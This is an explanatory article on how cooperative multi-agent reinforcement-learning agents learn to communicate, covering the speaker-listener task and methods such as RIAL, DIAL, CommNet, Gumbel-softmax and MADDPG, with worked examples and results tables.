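# Learned communication between cooperating reinforcement-learning agents: how it is trained, what the messages say and how they can be inspected

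## Why agents that see different things learn to send messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. The agents might be robots in a warehouse or sensors that track a target. In the cooperative case they all receive the same reward, so no agent can gain at the expense of the team. Often each agent sees only part of the situation, so the designers add a channel that lets the agents send one another symbols or numbers. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) explains that the symbols mean nothing at the start of training and that any meaning they acquire comes from use.

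### Reward, policy and critic

At each step, a single agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. It aims to maximize the return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent has observed and outputs a probability for each action.

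A Q-value, Q(h, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Here h is the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. An agent with a partial view needs this history because a single observation may fit many different states of the world. V(h) is the average return from the same history under the agent's policy. The advantage of an action, Q(h, a) − V(h), is how much better that action is than the agent's average choice.

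Some methods learn Q-values and simply pick the action with the highest one. Actor-critic methods train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future return. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest version, which after every step computes

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

where h′ is the history after the step. Suppose the critic's estimate was 5, the agent then received a reward of 1, the new estimate is 6, and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. The action turned out better than the critic's estimate, so training makes it more probable; a negative δ would make it less probable. The same δ also corrects the critic. The critic's only job is to improve the actor, and an agent that has finished learning can act without it.

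### The speaker-listener task

The cooperative communication task in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), now usually called speaker-listener, is a good running example. Two agents share a flat world with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the target. The speaker sees the target's colour but cannot move. The listener can move and sees where the landmarks are, but does not know which one is the target. At every step the speaker sends a symbol, the listener observes it, and the reward is higher the closer the listener is to the target.

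The Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener*, a maintained version of the task, has three possible symbols, five options for the listener (four directions or no move) and 25 steps per episode. The speaker observes only the identity of the target, so it cannot see where the listener has gone. The listener observes eleven numbers: two for its velocity, six for the relative positions of the landmarks and three for the message. None of these numbers gives a landmark's colour, so in this version the listener presumably tells the landmarks apart by their order in the observation.

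Lowe and colleagues found that several standard algorithms fail at this task when each agent learns alone, even though the speaker only has to report what it sees.

### The formal model

Researchers usually describe cooperative problems of this kind as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions, and not on how the world got there. Amato sets out the basic model, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, give a recent version with messages. With each agent's choices split in two, the parts are:

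- a set of n agents;
- a set of states, each a complete description of the world, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- for each agent i, a set of environment actions and a set of messages, from which it chooses a pair (uᵢ, mᵢ) at each step;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, u), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents together take the environment actions u = (u₁, …, uₙ);
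- a reward function R(s, u), which gives one number to the whole team, less the cost of the messages if they have one;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each private observation oᵢ in the new state;
- a channel, which fixes what each agent receives given what the others sent: an exact copy, a noisy copy or nothing;
- a discount factor γ, or a horizon, the number of steps after which the episode ends.

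A solution is a set of policies πᵢ(uᵢ, mᵢ | hᵢ), one for each agent. The history hᵢ now includes the messages agent i has received, but never the other agents' private observations. The best solution has the highest expected return for the team.

Formally, a message has no direct effect on the world because the transition function does not depend on it. The message enters a listener's history, the listener's policy responds, and only the resulting environment action can change the state. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential paper on learned messages between deep networks, makes the same distinction between messages and environment actions.

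Models differ in when agents receive messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) divides each step into two phases. In the first, each agent updates its beliefs from its own observation and chooses a message. In the second, it updates its beliefs again from the messages it receives and chooses an environment action. In Foerster and colleagues' model, a message arrives one step late, so its information is always a step old when the listener acts on it.

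### When a message is worth sending

Foerster and colleagues argue that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and each has a partial view. For example, in a simplified speaker-listener task, the listener makes a single choice among three landmarks, each equally likely to be the target. The reward is 1 for choosing the target and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the listener can only guess, so its expected reward is 1/3. With three symbols, the pair can reach an expected reward of 1. With two, the speaker has to use the same symbol for two landmarks, so the pair can reach at most 2/3. The channel can therefore raise the expected reward by 2/3 with three symbols and by 1/3 with two.

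If the listener can see the target, it earns a reward of 1 with or without the speaker, so the channel does not increase the reward. The channel also doesn't help if neither agent can see the target.

Pynadath and Tambe classify team problems by what the agents can observe. Under individual observability, each agent can determine the state from its own observations. Under non-observability, the agents get no feedback from the world. Messages about the state cannot help in either case, because the agents already know the state in the first and have no observations to share in the second. Messages can help when the agents' observations determine the state only if pooled (collective observability), or when even the pooled observations leave some doubt. In the speaker-listener task, the target's colour and the landmarks' positions together reveal everything that matters for the reward.

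Agents that see everything may still fail to coordinate if two joint plans are equally good. Amato gives the example of two agents that must choose the same action, where either action works and their individual Q-values cannot break the tie. A message could break it, but so could a plan the agents fixed beforehand.

How carefully agents must choose their messages depends on the channel. If messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and exactly, the best policy is for each agent to send its whole observation at every step. The team can then act as a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe show that this makes planning easier. Finding the best policies for a team is NEXP-complete in general without communication, but PSPACE-complete with free communication. Amato describes these classes as essentially doubly exponential and exponential, respectively. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*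 (2011) finds that when messages carry a penalty, planning in advance when to exchange information is as hard as the general problem with no communication.

These are worst-case results about planning with a known model of the world, and they do not predict how well a neural network will learn on a given task. They do show when a learned protocol is useful. Over a perfect channel, agents could send each other their raw observations, at least until there were too many to process. They need a code when the channel is narrow, slow or noisy, or when sending messages is penalized.

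### Cheap talk and breadcrumbs

Game theorists call messages that carry no penalty for sending "cheap talk". Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, note that researchers studying learned communication commonly assume it. The speaker faces no penalty for sending a symbol but has only three to choose from. A sender with interests of its own may have reason to mislead, but agents with one shared reward gain nothing by it, so the term does not imply deceit.

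The speaker and listener start without a shared convention. In the one-choice version of the task, the speaker has 27 possible rules for turning three colours into three symbols, and the listener has 27 for turning symbols into landmarks. Of the 729 combinations, six send the listener to the right landmark every time. All six are equally good, so the agents have no reason to prefer "symbol 1 for red" to "symbol 2 for red". If only one agent in a working pair changes its rule, the listener will go to the wrong landmark for at least one colour. Sending a symbol helps the agents earn reward only if the speaker's choice depends on the colour and the listener's move depends on the symbol. These conditions are close to what Lazaridou and Baroni discuss as positive signalling and positive listening.

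Agents can also inform one another without a channel. Ahilan and Dayan call communication implicit when it works by changing the shared environment, such as by scattering breadcrumbs. Explicit communication is separate from the environment and changes only what other agents observe. The two differ little mathematically. Amato points out that a problem with explicit messages can be written as an ordinary Dec-POMDP by including the messages in the actions and observations, and their costs in the reward. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* proves a related reduction, from direct to indirect communication, for problems in which one agent's observations can depend on another's actions. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that the distinction is sometimes blurry in real settings, but they keep it to isolate the effects of messages from those of other actions.

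A separate message channel makes communication easier to study. Ahilan and Dayan observe that what a listener receives usually follows in some simple way from what the speaker sent, while the effects of an action in the environment are generally hard to predict. A researcher can therefore swap one message for another, hold everything else fixed and see what changes. If agents communicated by leaving traces such as breadcrumbs, the researcher would have to alter the environment itself. The speaker-listener task avoids this problem because the speaker cannot move and so cannot leave traces.

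### Training together, acting apart

Amato distinguishes three ways of organising the learning. In the first, a single controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions, both during training and afterwards. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, controls all its units this way. This requires fast and reliable links at all times, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five moves each have 625 joint actions.

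At the other extreme, each agent learns alone from its own observations and the team's reward, treating the other agents as part of the environment. This is difficult because, as Lowe and colleagues explain, the other agents are learning too, so the environment keeps changing for reasons the agent cannot see. The problem is especially awkward with messages, since a listener may have just learned that a symbol goes with red when the speaker starts using it for blue.

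The compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training typically takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the other agents' observations or the true state. After training, each agent acts on its own. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally, and counts any method that uses central information during learning as an example. In one common form, the critic uses this extra information while each actor uses only its own observations. The critic still estimates the return of the agents' separate policies, not the return a controller with full information could achieve, which would be the wrong standard for agents that have to act on partial views.

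In its basic form, this scheme requires no communication during execution. Methods with learned communication loosen the scheme but keep its name, which can hide the difference. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) says that it relaxes the scheme by letting agents communicate. Foerster and colleagues also leave communication unrestricted during learning, then confine the agents to the limited channel. During execution, the agents still send messages, but the critic does not run.

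In the speaker-listener task, a central critic can take the target's colour, the landmarks' positions, the speaker's symbol and the listener's move together as input during training. The designers discard the critic after training, which leaves two small networks. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, each had two layers of 64 units. One network turns the target's colour into a symbol, and the other turns that symbol and the landmarks' positions into a move.

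## How a speaker learns what to send

Suppose the target in the speaker-listener task is red, the speaker sends symbol 2 and the listener heads for the blue landmark. The resulting low reward does not show whether the speaker sent the wrong symbol or the listener responded wrongly to the right one. Researchers have two main ways to train the speaker's network on such an episode. They can treat the message as another action, so that the speaker tries out symbols and comes to prefer those followed by high rewards. Or they can treat it as a connection between the two networks and trace the listener's error back through the message to the speaker. In 2016 Foerster and colleagues built one algorithm of each kind and compared them on the same tasks.

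### Messages as actions

Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL) is the trial-and-error version. It builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-value of every available action. In RIAL, each agent's network produces two lists of Q-values, one for environment actions and one for messages. An agent with five moves and three symbols therefore needs 8 outputs, instead of the 15 needed to list every pair of move and symbol. From each list, the agent picks the option with the highest Q-value, except that it chooses at random with a probability of 5% so that it keeps exploring.

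After each step, training moves the Q-value of the chosen message towards the reward plus γ times the best Q-value at the next step. It does not correct the Q-values of messages the agent did not send. The network is recurrent, so it carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. It also receives the agent's own last action and message as inputs.

Deep Q-learning normally stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, which is called experience replay. Foerster and colleagues switched replay off because old episodes can mislead the speaker. For example, if symbol 2 sent the listener to the red landmark in a stored episode, but the listener now responds to that symbol differently, training on the episode teaches the speaker something that is no longer true.

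RIAL's main difficulty is that a good message earns a reward only if the listener already responds to it correctly. Otherwise the speaker learns to avoid it. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how agents often get stuck with the speaker sending random symbols and the listener ignoring them. Neither can do better by changing alone. In some tasks the best response to even a nearly random speaker is still to ignore it, so the speaker doesn't get the slight reaction it could learn from. Many algorithms also add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards random symbols.

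### Messages as connections

A neural network learns by using gradients to adjust its weights. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly, and training moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts at the output and works back through the layers.

Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), the second algorithm, extends this process across agents. During training, the speaker's network outputs a real number, which goes straight into the listener's network. The listener chooses an environment action, and the reward is used to calculate how far off its Q-value was. Backpropagation carries this error back through the listener's network and the message into the speaker's network. The speaker thus learns whether a slightly higher or lower number would have reduced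 the listener's error. In RIAL, it would learn only how well the symbol it sent turned out.

After training, the agents have to use the narrow channel that the task allows, so DIAL converts each number into a bit. A unit between the two agents prepares for this. If m is the speaker's output, the listener receives

Logistic(N(m, σ)) during training, and 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0, in use.

N(m, σ) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1.

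Without the noise, a speaker could use 0.2 for one landmark, 0.3 for another and 0.4 for the third. The listener could learn this code in training, but the threshold would turn all three values into the same bit. Noise makes such codes useless from the start. With σ = 2 and m = 0, a noise draw one standard deviation either way moves the listener's input to 0.12 or 0.88. With m = 6, the same draws keep it above 0.98. The speaker can therefore send a reliable message only by pushing its output far from zero, where the threshold changes almost nothing.

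The amount of noise sets how much the channel can carry. Outputs between 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to values of m within a range about 10 wide. The listener can tell two values apart almost without error if they are about six standard deviations apart. When σ = 2, that spacing is 12, which leaves room for only one value towards each end of the range. By similar reasoning, Foerster and colleagues roughly estimate two bits, but their fuller calculation gives two distinguishable values, which is one bit. When σ = 0.5, the spacing falls to 3, so about four values fit, or two bits.

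### A game in which trial and error gets no signal

Foerster and colleagues use a toy game to explain why the two algorithms behave so differently. The speaker sees a random digit s₁ and the listener sees another, s₂, each either 0 or 1. The speaker sends one bit, the listener chooses action 1 or 2, and the reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂),

where a₂ is the listener's action. The listener should choose 2 if the digits match and 1 if they differ.

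At the start, the listener acts at random, so the speaker earns +1 half the time and −1 half the time whichever bit it sends. The average reward is 0 and the speaker's Q-values start at 0, so the expected error is 0 for both messages. Single episodes still change the Q-values, but on average the changes cancel out and RIAL doesn't favor either bit.

In DIAL, the correction to the message also depends on the slope of the listener's estimate, which is how much the listener's Q-value for its chosen action would rise if the message rose slightly. These slopes differ from case to case because the listener's starting weights are random. The table uses invented slopes. Since the Q-values start near 0, the correction is the reward times the slope, apart from a constant factor.

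| Listener's digit | Listener's action | Slope | Reward if s₁ = 0 | Reward if s₁ = 1 | Push if s₁ = 0 | Push if s₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | +1 | −1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0 | −1 | +1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Although the rewards average to zero, the pushes do not. Training raises the speaker's output when its digit is 0 and lowers it when its digit is 1, so the output starts to encode the digit. Once the two outputs differ, the listener can reduce its error by using the message. Its slopes then grow in the right directions, which makes the next pushes larger. The listener must react to the message at least a little for this to work, because DIAL would also stall if every slope were zero.

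The toy game is harder to learn by trial and error than the one-choice landmark task. In the landmark task, if the listener happens to go to the red landmark when it receives symbol 2, the speaker earns a reward for sending 2 when the target is red. In the toy game, the right action also depends on the listener's own digit, so a listener that responds to the message alone earns 0 on average, whatever the speaker does.

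### The digit games

Foerster and colleagues then tested both algorithms on two games with images of handwritten digits, where the agents also had to learn to recognise what they saw.

In the colour-digit game, two agents each see a red or green digit, send each other one bit and then choose between two actions. The bit can convey either the digit's colour or its parity (whether it is odd or even). Under the reward formula, an agent can earn 2 on average if it knows the parity of its partner's digit and 1 if it knows the colour. DIAL did substantially better than RIAL, which fluctuated around inferior protocols. Agents that could not communicate stayed at zero reward.

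The multi-step game lasts five steps. Each agent sees a grey digit from 0 to 9, sends one bit per step, and has to name the other agent's digit at the end. The last bit arrives too late to use, so four bits have to distinguish ten digits. RIAL failed to learn the game. DIAL reached optimal performance, and each agent learned a binary code for the digits. The first bit becomes useful only several steps later, when combined with the other three. Gradients can reach back to it through the whole sequence, whereas a speaker learning by trial and error has to guess which of its earlier choices mattered.

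The same game shows why DIAL needs noise. Foerster and colleagues varied σ and the number of steps, and compared performance in training with performance after the switch to bits. With σ = 0.5 and only one bit to send, the agents kept about 70% of their training performance. One bit cannot identify ten digits, so the network had encoded extra information in the real number, which the threshold removed. With four bits, the agents did not need to do this, and their performance did not drop after the switch. The code always became properly binary with enough noise, but never without any.

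### One network for all agents

Both algorithms worked better when the agents shared parameters, meaning that they all used a single set of weights. Each agent still ran its own copy on its own observations, and it received its own index as an input so that it could specialise. Sharing leaves fewer weights to learn, and it helps communication because the agents don't have to develop compatible codes from separate starting points. In a four-agent puzzle about prisoners and a light switch, RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents with no communication. DIAL without sharing did about as well as RIAL, so some of DIAL's advantage depended on sharing.

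*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), reports a comparison that better isolates the effect of the gradients. An earlier algorithm for the same puzzle also shared weights but passed no gradients between agents. It took about 20,000 episodes to converge, while DIAL took about 1,000.

Parameter sharing remains common. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, note that it speeds up learning when agents have a common reward, but makes them less likely to develop different behaviours. Agents can also share parameters through the communication channel. In a small experiment in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), agents that broadcast their policy parameters while learning had better median performance and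 results that varied less from run to run. In the speaker-listener task, parameter sharing is impractical because one agent only sends symbols and the other only moves.

### CommNet and averaged hidden states

DIAL turns messages into bits after training. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, skipped this step and let agents exchange vectors of real numbers in use as well. Their model, CommNet, has no separate code for messages. Each agent j has a hidden state xⱼ, the vector of numbers inside its network that represents its situation, and this vector is also what it sends. In each round of communication, agent j receives the average of the other agents' hidden states and updates its own:

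cⱼ = average of xₖ over all k ≠ j, then xⱼ ← f(xⱼ, cⱼ).

All agents use the same function f, which receives the average of the other agents' vectors. In a team of three, agent 1 receives (x₂ + x₃)/2. The agents can communicate for several rounds before they act, and the gradient of the training objective flows back through every round. Because f receives an average, the number and order of the agents can change without changing the network, but a listener cannot tell which agent sent what unless the vectors happen to include that information.

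Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500. Each agent knew only its own number, and the five had to pull five different levers. With reinforcement learning, CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers on average, against 59% for agents without communication. Choosing at random would have covered about 67%, so the baseline was weak, but CommNet still did far better than chance.

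In a second test, cars had to cross a road junction without colliding. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with agents that learned to send discrete symbols as actions. With one type of recurrent network, 1.6% of CommNet's runs had at least one collision, compared with 8.4% of runs with discrete symbols and 9.4% of runs without communication. On a harder map the figures were 22.5%, 28.2% and 26.9%, so the discrete symbols did not help there.

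These results favour CommNet, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the symbols carried less information than the vectors and the agents learned them differently. In a later paper, *Learning emergent discrete message communication for cooperative reinforcement learning* (2021), agents with discrete messages performed comparably to agents with continuous ones, using a much smaller vocabulary, which suggests that the format matters less than the training.

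### Passing gradients through discrete symbols

Discrete messages suit digital channels and are easier to inspect, but they block gradients. If a speaker outputs 1 whenever m > 0, a tiny change in m almost never changes the output, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump and backpropagation provides no useful training signal. Researchers have found several ways around this.

The simplest method is the straight-through estimator. The speaker sends a hard 0 or 1, but backpropagation treats the threshold as if it had passed m along unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the resulting gradient is biased, meaning it is wrong on average and not just noisy. The gradient has the right sign for a single layer, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers.

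The Gumbel-softmax method is for choosing among several symbols. It starts from an exact way of drawing a symbol at random: take the logarithm of each symbol's probability pₖ, add a random number gₖ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and pick the symbol with the highest total. The method then replaces "pick the highest" with a smooth version that gives every symbol a share:

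yₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how much the message blends the symbols. Suppose the three symbols have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The second symbol has the highest total. At τ = 1 the listener receives the mixture (0.37, 0.54, 0.09), and at τ = 0.1 it receives (0.02, 0.98, 0.00), which is almost a pure symbol. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains that the mixture becomes an exact sample as τ approaches 0 and a uniform blend as τ grows. Gradients can pass because every yₖ changes smoothly with the probabilities.

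In training, though, the listener gets mixtures that it will never see in use. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) kept τ at 1 throughout training and switched to real samples for testing. But when Havrylov and Titov (2017) made such a switch in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, communication success dropped by up to 20%. They fixed this by having the speaker send a real symbol while backpropagation uses the slope of the mixture. The listener then gets real symbols in both training and use, but the gradient is biased.

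### How the methods compare

Havrylov and Titov compared the combined method with REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error learning method that makes a message more probable if it led to a better result than usual. REINFORCE's gradient is correct on average, but single estimates are very noisy. In their game, a speaker sees a photograph and sends a string of symbols, and a listener has to find the photograph among 128. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and ended with less effective protocols, but it did better when messages were a single symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that in this easier case it matters more for the gradient to be correct on average than to be less noisy. They also measured how far bias turned the combined method's gradient away from the true one. After the first 400 updates, the two were within 90 degrees of each other more than 99% of the time,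 which is close enough for the method to make progress.

After this, many researchers adopted Gumbel-softmax, and *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) describes it as the default. In preliminary experiments for *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), however, a hybrid method converged fastest and most reliably. It trained the speaker by trial and error, with a REINFORCE-like update, and the listener by ordinary backpropagation. In both that paper's game and Havrylov and Titov's, the listener only has to identify something, so it can learn from the correct answer. An agent that must act over many steps for a reward gets a weaker signal, so the methods may rank differently on such tasks.

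In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) compared five methods in DIAL, using agents that do act for a reward. The methods were DIAL's original noise unit, the straight-through estimator, Gumbel-softmax, and straight-through versions of the noise unit and Gumbel-softmax. In the straight-through noise unit, the speaker adds noise and sends a hard bit, while backpropagation uses the smooth function. The table gives average scores over five runs; higher is better.

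| Task | Noise unit | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Noise unit, straight-through | Gumbel-softmax, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matching numbers with bit errors (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker-listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker-listener, central critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
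| One speaker, several listeners, central critic | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

In the matching tasks, each agent receives a number, broadcasts one message and decides whether everyone got the same number. With 256 possible numbers and no errors, agents trained with the plain straight-through estimator scored close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations. The other methods only began to improve after 15,000, because noise drowns out the message until the speaker has learned to push its outputs far from zero.

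The noise seems to help on other tasks. When Vanneste and colleagues flipped a random bit in half of the messages, agents using the plain straight-through estimator never learned a working code and sent the same messages for both possible numbers. Agents using the other methods learned codes that worked despite the errors. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that the noise makes the speaker explore more messages, but did not test this separately.

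They recommend the noise unit with a straight-through gradient as the only method that never failed. The table only partly supports this, because the method scored −30.0 in the Q-learning version of speaker-listener, close to the worst result and well behind plain Gumbel-softmax. Each method had five runs, and results differed widely between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the best choice depends on the task and the rest of the training algorithm.

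### What researchers use now

Backpropagation through messages has become standard. Chen and colleagues describe gradient flow between agents as widely used, and Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues report that agents often learn communication end to end in this way. However, recent systems often replace DIAL's Q-learning with MAPPO, an actor-critic method that uses a central critic and limits how far a policy can change in one update.

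Attention has largely replaced CommNet's plain average, according to *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026). With attention, the listener's network computes a weight for each incoming message, so a car at a junction can give more weight to a message from a car about to cross its path than to one from a car driving away. Because the weights are smooth functions, gradients pass through them to every sender.

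Canesse and colleagues' system, SLIM, also separates the message from the hidden state, using a separate small network to compress what the agent has observed into a message. In CommNet, one vector serves as both the agent's working memory and its message, so a smaller message also means less working memory. On a medium-difficulty version of the junction task, with the same limit of 64 numbers per agent and step, SLIM's cars got through without a collision in 97% of runs and CommNet's in 77%. On an easy version, the figures were 99% and 31%.

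CommNet's low score on the easy version is odd, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported a failure rate of only 0.3% on their own easy version. But Canesse and colleagues' cars cannot see at all, whereas in most of the 2016 experiments cars could see the cells around them, and the training also differs. Scores from separate papers are therefore a poor guide to which architecture is better, even if the task has the same name.

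A newer technique for discrete channels needs neither noisy trial and error nor biased gradients. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a method in which the speaker and listener share a source of random numbers. The speaker adds a random number ε to its signal, rounds the result to one of a set of evenly spaced levels, and sends the level's number. The listener looks up the level and subtracts the same ε.

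For example, let the signal be 0.40, the levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ε = 0.08. The speaker adds ε to the signal, rounds the resulting 0.48 to 0.375 and sends "level 1", counting from 0. The listener subtracts ε from 0.375 and gets 0.295. This is off by about 0.1, but the error behaves like random noise that does not depend on the signal, so if the signal rises by 0.01, the received value also rises by 0.01 on average. Gradients can therefore pass back without bias, although only whole numbers cross the channel. Both agents must keep their random number generators synchronised during training and use.

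Kapoor and colleagues added this channel to a plain Transformer, the general-purpose attention network behind most language models, and trained it with MAPPO. The resulting model matched or outperformed several architectures designed specifically for communication, so how gradients pass through the channel may matter more than an elaborate architecture around it.

### When agents cannot share gradients

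To pass gradients between agents, the training algorithm needs access to the inside of every agent's network. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively treats the agents as a single entity. The requirement is no obstacle when one organisation trains the whole team in a simulator, but it rules the method out for agents that different organisations train separately or that must keep learning after deployment.

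Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL-style learning and gave each agent an extra training goal. The speaker's goal rewards it for using all its symbols about equally often overall, while choosing less randomly in any given situation. The listener's goal rewards it for acting differently from how it would act without messages. The algorithm estimates that behavior by running the listener's policy network a second time with zeros in place of the messages, and training the output to predict the choices the listener makes when it receives them. These goals get the agents to start using the channel, so that the ordinary reward can then improve how they use it. They don't make the messages useful on their own, because a speaker can satisfy its goal by reporting irrelevant details, and most ways of reacting to messages do harm. In a treasure hunt on a grid, agents with these goals learned to communicate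 more consistently and performed better.

Agents can also learn messages through prediction instead of by maximizing reward. In Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi's *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), each agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get. The agent draws its messages from the state of this model and learns them as part of the same prediction task, and no gradients pass between agents. This lets a speaker learn even when it gets no reward, as in one test where a stationary agent sees where a reward lies on a 4 × 4 grid but never receives any itself. A RIAL speaker in its place would have nothing to learn from, but Dreamer-CPC agents did better than agents without communication. In a second test, where important observations are temporarily missing, they earned four to five times the return of an earlier prediction-based method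 whose messages reflected only the current observation.

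## What the central critic does with messages

Trial and error gives a speaker only the team's reward to learn from, and gradients through the channel require access to the inside of the listener's network. A central critic instead learns during training to estimate how good each combination of observations, messages and moves is, and the speaker's network learns from those estimates.

### How MADDPG trains a speaker

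MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues introduced together with the speaker-listener task. Each agent has an actor, which sees only that agent's observation, and a critic, which sees everyone's. The critic of agent i computes

Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N),

where x usually contains the observations of all N agents, and a₁ to a_N are their actions at that step. A message counts as an action like any other. In the speaker-listener task, a₁ is the speaker's symbol and a₂ is the listener's move. The critic's input therefore includes both the symbol the listener has just received and the one the speaker is now sending. Agents have separate critics so that the method also works when their rewards conflict. Here they share a reward, so both critics estimate the same return.

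Training alternates between improving the critics and improving the actors. To improve a critic, the algorithm draws a stored step, consisting of the observations x, the actions, the reward rᵢ and the next observations x′. It then computes a target,

y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), with aₖ′ = μₖ′(oₖ′),

and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)². Here μₖ is the policy of agent k and oₖ′ is its next observation. Qᵢ′ and μₖ′ are copies of the networks that change slowly, so that the target does not jump with every update.

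A message gets its value through the target y. It cannot affect the current reward because the listener has not received it yet. The message arrives in the listener's next observation, the listener's policy maps that observation to a move, and the critic's estimate for that move goes into y.

Suppose the target is red and the current reward is −1. If the speaker sends symbol 1, the listener will next move towards the red landmark, and the critic's estimate there is −2. If the speaker sends symbol 2, the listener will move towards blue, and the estimate is −4. With γ = 0.95, the value Lowe and colleagues used, the targets are −1 + 0.95 × (−2) = −2.9 for symbol 1 and −1 + 0.95 × (−4) = −4.8 for symbol 2. The critic learns that symbol 1 is better by 1.9 when the target is red.

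The speaker's policy then follows the critic's gradient:

∇θᵢJ = E[∇θᵢμᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇aᵢQᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

J is the expected return, θᵢ is the weights of agent i's policy, and E is an average over stored steps. The first factor is how the speaker's output would change if the weights changed slightly, and the second is how much the critic's estimate would rise if that output changed slightly. Their product gives the change in the weights that raises the estimate. In the example, this change makes the speaker more likely to send symbol 1 when it sees red. The critic's slope is useful only if the output can change smoothly, so Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax method for discrete symbols.

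DIAL gets the corresponding slope from the listener's own network, while MADDPG gets it from the critic, which must learn from experience how the listener's responses affect the return. MADDPG therefore works with any channel, but the speaker's feedback is only as accurate as the critic's current estimates.

The target also requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues tested a version in which each agent instead learns a model of the others by observing their actions. The speaker's model of the listener remained fairly inaccurate, but the pair succeeded as often as with the true policies and learned almost as fast.

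### Results on the speaker-listener task

Lowe and colleagues trained MADDPG and five other algorithms on the task for 25,000 episodes, with ten random seeds each.

| Algorithm | Episodes in which the listener reached the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% | 0.133 |
| DDPG | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| DQN (deep Q-learning) | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
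| REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.333 |

DDPG is the most informative comparison because it is the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. Each DDPG critic takes only its own agent's observation and action as input.

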